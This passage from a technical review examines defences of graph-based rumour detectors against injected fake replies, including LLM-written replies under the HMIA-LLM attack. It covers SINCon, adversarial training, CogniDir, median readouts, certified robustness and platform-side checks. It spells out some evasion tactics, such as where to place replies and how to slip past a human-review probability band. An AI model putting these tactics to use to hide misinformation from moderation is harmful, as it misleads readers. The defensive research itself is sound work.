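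A reader would probably not suspect a single reply such as "Council engineers test every supply daily", but might suspect fifty replies that all discuss water in general and never address whether this tap water is safe. If the replies were modelled on IBAttack's rule, the reader would be more likely to notice repetition, because each reply stays close to the message above it.

Zhang and colleagues state that text from language models is often indistinguishable from human writing. They cite two 2023 studies, one about stories and the other about whether people identify machine-written text better when they work together. Readers of a rumour thread face a different task, because the texts are much shorter and genuine replies may also be odd or off topic.

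The experiments on injection tested other observers, if they tested any:

| Work | What it checked | Human readers | Live platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, re-run of HMIA-LLM | the rumour detectors' verdicts only | no | no |
| Jin and colleagues, IBAttack, main experiments | the detector's accuracy on unaltered threads | no | no |
| Lyu and colleagues, ATAG-LLM | a GNN that resists dissimilar neighbours | no | no |
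| Chen and colleagues, HAO | homophily and filters based on it | no | no |
| Wang, Nie and colleagues | four bot detectors | no | no |

IBAttack produces feature vectors, so testing whether readers notice its messages would first require sentences to match them. HMIA-LLM already produces sentences, so researchers could mix its replies into real threads and ask people to pick them out. The test would have to count genuine replies marked as fake as well as fakes found, because a reader who marked every reply as fake would find all 50 injected ones. It should also show some people single replies and others the whole thread, since the 50 fakes may be noticeable together even if none is noticeable alone.

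## What makes a detector harder to mislead?

If a platform can't reliably pick out fake replies, its detector has to reach the right verdict with the fakes still in the thread. Most published defences change how the detector learns. Others change how it combines messages, and a few come with a proof that adding up to a certain number of messages can't change the verdict.

### SINCon

HMIA-LLM attaches its replies to the best connected message, where it expects them to have the most effect. SINCon, the defence by Zhang and colleagues, tries to take that advantage away. It trains the detector so that well connected messages affect the verdict about as much as obscure ones. For each training thread, it does the following:

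1. It ranks the messages by influence, using the same link-count score as the attacker.
2. It makes two copies of the thread, one with the top tenth of messages masked and one with the bottom tenth masked.
3. The detector turns the original and both copies into thread vectors.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the three vectors become more alike, while vectors from different threads stay apart.

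A tenth of our tap water thread is less than one message, so we'll round up to one. The source post has the highest score, so the first copy hides the claim. The second hides message 3 (the denial) or message 7 (a reshare), which tie for the lowest score. The detector then has to represent the thread in much the same way with or without the claim. This is an odd thing to teach it, because the source post is the one message that an outside attacker can't affect. In an average Weibo thread, the top tenth has about 82 messages, but the source post will nearly always be among them.

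Let $\mathbf{s}_i$ be the vector of thread $i$, and let $\mathbf{s}_i^{\text{imp}}$ and $\mathbf{s}_i^{\text{ump}}$ be the vectors of its copies without the important and the unimportant messages. Writing $S(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$ for $\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant, the loss for one thread is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SINCon}}=-\log\frac{S(\mathbf{s}_i^{\text{imp}},\mathbf{s}_i^{\text{ump}})+S(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_i^{\text{ump}})+S(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_i^{\text{imp}})}{S(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\big[S(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_j)+S(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_j^{\text{ump}})+S(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_j^{\text{imp}})\big]}.$$

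The top line compares the three versions of the same thread. The bottom line, apart from its constant first term, compares the thread with the other threads in the training batch. So the loss is small when a thread resembles its own masked copies and differs from the other threads.

For example, take a batch of two threads with $\tau=1$, and suppose the other thread's versions all have a similarity of 0.2 to ours. If our three versions have similarities of 0.9 to each other, the loss is −0.15. If those similarities fall to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.25. A detector could make all the versions match by giving every thread the same vector, but that would raise the loss to 0.29.

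The full training objective adds this term to the ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}(G)+\alpha_1\big[\mathcal{L}(G^{\text{imp}})+\mathcal{L}(G^{\text{ump}})\big]+\alpha_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SINCon}}.$$

The term weighted by $\alpha_1$ penalises wrong verdicts on the masked copies too. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha_1$ to 0.00001 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.01 on Twitter, and both to 0.0001 on Weibo. These weights are tiny for terms that are supposed to change the detector's behaviour a great deal, which is one reason to want an independent re-run.

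### How much SINCon helps

Across 18 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, SINCon raised accuracy under attack by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The largest gain was 36.1 points, from 0.493 to 0.854, for GACL on Weibo. The table below covers the runs in which the surrogate and target are the same kind of detector. As before, it converts accuracies into shares of flipped rumours on the assumption that accuracy covers the whole test set. The last column gives the highest share for any of the three surrogates.

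| Detector | Dataset | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, SINCon | Rumours flipped, undefended | Rumours flipped, SINCon | Rumours flipped, SINCon, worst surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN | Twitter | 0.760 | 0.883 | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| GACL | Twitter | 0.535 | 0.825 | 68% | 7% | 7% |
| GARD | Twitter | 0.685 | 0.771 | 41% | 22% | 22% |
| BiGCN | Weibo | 0.646 | 0.870 | 54% | 8% | 21% |
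| GACL | Weibo | 0.493 | 0.854 | 86% | 10% | 22% |
| GARD | Weibo | 0.719 | 0.823 | 43% | 19% | 19% |

Accuracy on threads without an attack falls by about 1.4 points on average. Some of the summary figures in the paper don't match its own results table, though the differences don't change the overall finding. The text gives 1.59 points as the smallest gain under attack and 2.55 as the largest loss without an attack, but the table contains a gain of 1.41 (GARD on Weibo) and a loss of 2.71 (BiGCN on Twitter). The paper also gives the average loss without an attack as 1.38 points in one place and 1.48 in another, and the table supports 1.38.

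The paper's explanation for the improvement is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors trained with randomly chosen messages masked did worse than those trained with SINCon, and they take this as evidence that balancing influence is crucial. On Weibo, BiGCN with random masking scored 0.802 under attack and 0.843 without one, while BiGCN with SINCon's masking scored 0.870 and 0.909. The attack therefore lowered the score by about four points in both cases. Similarly, on Weibo, an attack using replies prepared on BiGCN lowered GACL's score by less than one point with SINCon and not at all with random masking. Masking almost any messages therefore seems to reduce the attack's effect, and choosing them by influence mainly keeps the detector accurate on ordinary threads.

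That may still be the more useful property, because a platform would hardly accept a defence that lowered accuracy by seven points when there was no attack, as random masking did for BiGCN.

### Did the attacker adapt to the defence?

Zhang and colleagues ran HMIA-LLM with its original settings and report no attack designed to get around SINCon. They also don't say whether the surrogates in the defended runs were trained with SINCon.

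An attacker who knew about SINCon could try several obvious changes. SINCon decides which messages to mask using the same score that the attack uses to place replies, so the attacker could place them by some other rule. They could also choose texts by their effect on the detector's probability instead of by similarity, or prepare them on a surrogate trained with SINCon. The last column of the table gives an idea of how much the choice of attack matters, even when only the surrogate changes. With SINCon, replies prepared on another BiGCN flip 8% of BiGCN's Weibo rumours, whereas replies prepared on GACL flip 21%.

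Defences for other kinds of graph have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven popular ones before running any experiments. For each, they built an attack using full knowledge of the model, including its defence. If a defence cut links between dissimilar nodes, for instance, the attacker could limit the search to links the defence would keep. If part of a defence gave no usable gradient, the attacker replaced that part with a smoother approximation while searching, then tested the result on the intact defence.

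Most of the seven were at best slightly better than a plain GCN with no defence, and some were worse. The weakest, which simplifies the table of links before the GNN processes it, fell to 24% accuracy in one setting and 9% in another.

Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked links in a citation network, so their figures don't apply to reply trees, but their reason for insisting on adaptive attacks does. Every attack gives only an upper limit on a detector's robustness, because a better attack may exist. If SINCon stops one attack, it may still fail against another. Mujkanovic and colleagues concede in a footnote that stopping one attack still has some value, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model.

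### Training on generated replies

A more direct approach is to train the detector on attacked threads with the correct labels. Song, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversary-Aware Rumor Detection*, several years before HMIA-LLM. Their generator writes one reply to a thread and selects which message the reply answers, because placement can affect the detector's prediction. In one example, the detector's probability of "rumour" ranged from 30% to 70% depending on where they attached the same reply.

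Training has three stages. In the first, the detector learns to recognise rumours while the generator learns to predict the next real reply in a thread, so that it writes like a person. In the second, the detector stays fixed and the generator learns to make it misclassify threads, but is still penalised for unnatural text. In the third, the generator stays fixed and the detector learns to classify the attacked threads correctly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

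| | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on attacks, clean threads | 93.5 | 90.2 | 84.8 |
| Before training on attacks, one generated reply | 71.1 | 59.8 | 74.9 |
| After training on attacks, one generated reply | 92.4 | 87.9 | 82.5 |
| After training on attacks, clean threads | 93.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |

A fall of 30 points from a single reply is large, given that HMIA-LLM has 50 replies. This is partly because Song and colleagues dropped empty reshares and lost deleted tweets, which left an average of 23 messages per thread in Twitter16 instead of about 250. The attacker can also see the detector's weights, and tries to flip verdicts in both directions. The detector's design probably matters too. It processes the whole thread with a transformer in which every word can attend to every other word, so a new reply can change the feature vectors of genuine messages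 before they reach the GNN, whereas in BiGCN those vectors stay the same.

The detector also has an edge filter, which learns how important each link is. Removing the filter lowered accuracy under attack from 71.1% to 62.2% on Twitter15 but hardly changed it on PHEME. The published formula adds this learned importance to the link's existing weight. If the importance lies between 0 and 1, the filter can at most double a link's weight and can never remove the link.

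After training on attacks, the detector almost completely resists the generator, and its clean accuracy falls by less than one point. But the three stages end before the generator can train against the improved detector. The recovery from 71% to 92% therefore shows only that the detector learned to handle this generator's existing replies. With further training, the generator might find new replies that mislead it.

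GACL shows how narrow such protection can be. Like SINCon, it uses contrastive training, which pulls some pairs of thread vectors together and pushes others apart. GACL also trains on adversarial samples, yet HMIA-LLM hid more rumours from it than from either of the other undefended detectors. With SINCon added, GACL became one of the more robust detectors. Knowing that a detector was adversarially trained is evidently of little use without knowing which attacks it was trained against.

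### Several kinds of malicious comment

*CogniDir* is meant to widen the range of attacks used in training. Its detector encodes an article and its comments with BERT and combines them by attention, without a graph. After each round of training, the method measures how badly the detector handles each of three kinds of malicious comment (distorted facts, confused logic and emotional manipulation) and adjusts the mix of comments for the next round.

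For kind $j$, let $a_j$ be the detector's accuracy on a validation set and $q_j$ the typical probability it gives to the right answer there. The vulnerability score and the share of comments in the next round are

$$s_j=-a_j\log q_j-(1-a_j)\log(1-q_j),\qquad \bar p_j=\frac{s_j+1}{\sum_k (s_k+1)}.$$

Early in training, the detector's accuracy was 0.82 on distorted facts, 0.69 on confused logic and 0.59 on emotional manipulation. If its probabilities match its accuracies, these types make up 31%, 34% and 35% of the comments in the "adaptive" mixture. With six comments per article, that is 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 comments, which the paper's rounding rule turns into two of each, the same as an even mixture. The scores would have to be much more uneven to change this.

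This makes one reported result puzzling. When random numbers replaced the vulnerability scores, the F1 score after training fell from 0.945 to 0.821 on Weibo16, and by more on the other two datasets. Perhaps the random scores did harm by producing very uneven mixtures. If so, the comparison shows that uneven mixtures are bad, and a fixed even mixture would be a fairer baseline.

The next table compares the F1 scores of CogniDir's own detector and two others. The last column gives the score under the same attack after training on malicious comments.

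| Dataset | Detector | Original comments | Under attack | Under attack, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| Weibo16 | GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.867 |
| Weibo16 | CogniDir | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |
| Weibo20 | dEFEND | 0.884 | 0.557 | 0.585 |
| Weibo20 | GenFEND | 0.892 | 0.640 | 0.761 |
| Weibo20 | CogniDir | 0.936 | 0.728 | 0.947 |
| RumourEval-19 | dEFEND | 0.648 | 0.407 | 0.687 |
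| RumourEval-19 | GenFEND | 0.662 | 0.456 | 0.606 |
| RumourEval-19 | CogniDir | 0.822 | 0.552 | 0.812 |

After training, CogniDir regains nearly all the performance it lost. The test sets are small (182, 296 and 55 items), and only 16 of the 55 items in RumourEval-19 are fake, so a couple of changed verdicts would move its F1 score noticeably. Over three runs, however, CogniDir's scores after training varied by only one or two points.

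In some rows, the trained detector does better under attack than it originally did on clean comments, which shouldn't happen if the injected comments are purely misleading. One possible cause is that the attacker always pushes towards the wrong verdict, so a detector that recognises a malicious comment can infer the opposite of what it claims. If a machine-written comment says a story is false, the story is probably true. The effect was strongest when a single language model wrote both the training and the test comments. F1 on RumourEval-19 rose to 0.924, against 0.822 on the original comments. *CogniDir* treats this as a likely sign that the detector had learned the model's style, so it mixes three language models in its main experiments. The same three still write the test comments, and the paper acknowledges that it did not thoroughly test attacks from unseen models or prompts.

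A detector trained against HMIA-LLM could learn an even simpler shortcut. The attack adds replies only to rumours, so the detector could classify any thread containing that kind of reply as a rumour. This would give excellent results in tests, but on a real platform somebody could get a true post flagged by adding the same kind of reply to it.

### Medians and trimmed means

A detector can combine messages in a way that limits how much any few of them can affect the result, instead of learning to recognise fakes. Suppose seven genuine messages have scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and a positive result means "rumour". Their mean is 0.3. An attacker adds three replies that score −0.9 each.

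| Readout | Before the attack | After three fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped from each end | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Trimmed mean, three dropped from each end | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The mean flips but the median doesn't, and it would take six such replies to bring the median down to zero. Making the fakes more extreme doesn't help the attacker against the median, because a score of −50 counts the same as −0.9. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging, also works well if it drops at least as many messages from each end as the attacker adds.

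Numbers do help, however. Fifty fakes in a thread of ten genuine messages are the majority, and the median will be one of theirs.

Replacing the mean with the median or a trimmed mean can make detection worse when the informative messages are a minority. For example, a false post might have seven casual responses that score −0.1 each and three careful corrections that score 0.8 each. The mean is 0.17, so the detector correctly labels the post a rumour. The median is −0.1, and so is the trimmed mean if it drops three scores from each end, so both miss the rumour even without an attack. A rule that uses only the scores cannot distinguish three unusual fakes from three unusual corrections. The problem is likely to be worst early on because, as Tao and colleagues observed, false posts often attract agreement first and debunking later.

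Researchers have mostly put robust averages inside the GNN layers, where each node combines its neighbours' vectors with its own. This works less well in a reply tree than in a dense graph. Most replies have no responses, so an ordinary reply combines two vectors, its own and its parent's, and the median of two numbers is their mean. Inside the layers, a median could mainly protect the source post and the few other messages with many responses. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven defences, including one that uses a soft median, a smooth version that still allows training by gradients. It, too, was less robust than its original evaluation had suggested.

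### Proving that k replies can't change the verdict

A certificate is a proof that adding up to $k$ messages to a given thread cannot change the detector's verdict, whatever their content or position. Unlike an experiment, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, get such a proof by voting. They use a hash function, which turns a node's identifier into a fixed but arbitrary number, to sort the nodes of a graph into $T$ groups. The detector classifies each group separately, and the most common answer wins. For the classification of whole graphs, they remove all other nodes from each group, since an outside node could otherwise still enter the readout. An injected node then appears in only one group and can change only one vote. If the winning class has $c_a$ votes and the runner-up $c_b$, the certificate covers

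$$k=\left\lfloor\frac{c_a-c_b-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added nodes, where $t$ is 0 or 1 depending on which class wins ties.

Suppose we sort a thread into 31 groups, and 23 vote "rumour" and 8 vote "non-rumour". Then $k=7$, because seven fakes could change at most seven votes, which leaves 16 to 15, but an eighth might flip the verdict. To certify the budget of 50 that HMIA-LLM uses, the winning side would need a lead of 100 votes, which requires at least 100 groups. An average Weibo thread would then have about eight messages per group. An average PHEME thread has 31 messages in Jin and colleagues' version of the data and about 18 in Song and colleagues', so most groups would be empty.

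The source post is a further difficulty, because it would end up in just one group and its words would influence only one vote. An outsider can't edit the source post, so a rumour detector could copy it into every group without weakening the guarantee against injected replies, each of which would still affect only its own group. Li and Wang don't make this change, because they also protect against attackers who alter existing nodes.

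Li and Wang could certify the correct class for about 60% of test graphs when up to 10 changes were allowed. Their real-world tests use Amazon products and vulnerable C++ code.

An earlier method, *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), works by random deletion. The defender makes many copies of the graph, deletes each node with probability $p_n$ and each link with probability $p_e$, and lets the copies vote. If an attacker injects $\rho$ nodes with $\tau$ links each, the chance that none of them stays connected is

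$$\tilde p=\Big(p_n+(1-p_n)(p_e+p_n-p_ep_n)^{\tau}\Big)^{\rho}.$$

Whenever that happens, the vote is the same as it would have been without the attack. Each fake reply has one link. If we delete 90% of the messages and no links, $\tilde p$ is 0.90 for ten fakes. A class that won 95% of the votes before the attack would then keep at least 86%, a safe majority.

The method certifies the classification of a single node, where a fake disconnected from that node is harmless. In a whole-thread readout, a disconnected reply still counts, so the random deletion has to remove the fake itself. The chance of removing all $k$ fakes is $0.9^k$, so the same 95% of votes would protect against six fakes. The detector would also have to judge every thread from a tenth of its messages. The guarantee is slightly uncertain because the defender estimates the votes from a sample of copies.

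*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) certifies a much larger share of nodes by certifying many together. Earlier certificates assume that the attacker can use the entire budget on each target, which is too pessimistic if all the targets share one budget. On Citeseer, with injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph, the share of certified nodes rose from 0% to 81.2%. This could help a detector that classifies stories in one user-post sharing graph. It would not help with reply trees in which every thread has its own budget, because the earlier assumption is correct there.

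None of these three methods has a certified $k$ for rumour threads. In their survey of misinformation and language models, Wei and colleagues mention work on making GNN-based detectors provably robust, but only against poisoned training data and backdoors. The certified number of replies is currently unknown for attacks that add replies later, which are the attacks this literature studies most.

### What a platform can do outside the model

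Some protections don't require a better detector. A platform can see which account wrote each reply, so it could give less weight to accounts with little history. In our earlier averaging example, seven fake messages flip a thread of 20 genuine ones. If new accounts count for a tenth as much as established ones, an attacker using new accounts needs 67.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Rumor Detection with A Novel Graph Neural Network Approach*, give some support to using account information. They built a detector that also learns which users tend to behave alike, attacked it through the graph, the comments and both together, and found these user patterns hard to subvert. Relying too much on account information is still risky, because the fake-share attacks on user-post graphs exploited the accounts' histories.

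Such a rule would penalise honest newcomers. If half of the genuine repliers in the example also have new accounts, an attacker needs 37 fakes instead of 67, and the platform largely silences ten real people. One of them might be a resident who joined that morning to say that the tap water was fine. People who rarely post or who delete their old posts for privacy would also lose influence.

A platform could also wait to judge a thread until it is long enough that a few dozen fakes can't dominate it. In the averaging example, 50 fakes fail once there are 150 genuine messages. At the average rate in the Weibo data, a thread would take about 19 days to reach that number. Popular threads grow much faster at first, but most conversations would never reach 150 messages, so they would never get a verdict. The attacker's own replies would also count toward the minimum unless the platform counted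 only established accounts.

Waiting for replies improves accuracy at first. On Twitter15, Song and colleagues found that detectors were right about 75% of the time when a post had just appeared, and that theirs reached about 85% within minutes. During those minutes, readers see false claims without a warning. As a compromise, the platform could judge short threads by the source post alone and count the replies only later. This would sacrifice some accuracy, and people whose true posts sound suspicious would have to wait for the replies to clear them.

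Finally, a person could review threads near the decision boundary. This is unusually well suited to catching HMIA-LLM, because the attack stops at the first "non-rumour" verdict and so tends to leave the probability of "rumour" just below 0.5. A reviewer who checked everything between 0.35 and 0.65 would probably see many of the flipped threads. But an attacker who knew the range could add a few more replies to push the probability below it. The attacker would find it harder to avoid a rule that sends a thread to review whenever the replies overturn a confident verdict based on the source post alone, since overturning that verdict is often the purpose of the attack.

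Wei and colleagues list auditable verification with human reviewers among the field's open challenges. Human review takes time, which delays ordinary users' posts. If a platform judges 100,000 threads a day and sends 5% to review, at five minutes each, it needs more than 400 hours of reviewers' work every day. An attacker could also lengthen the queue by adding replies to true posts until the detector can't classify them with confidence.
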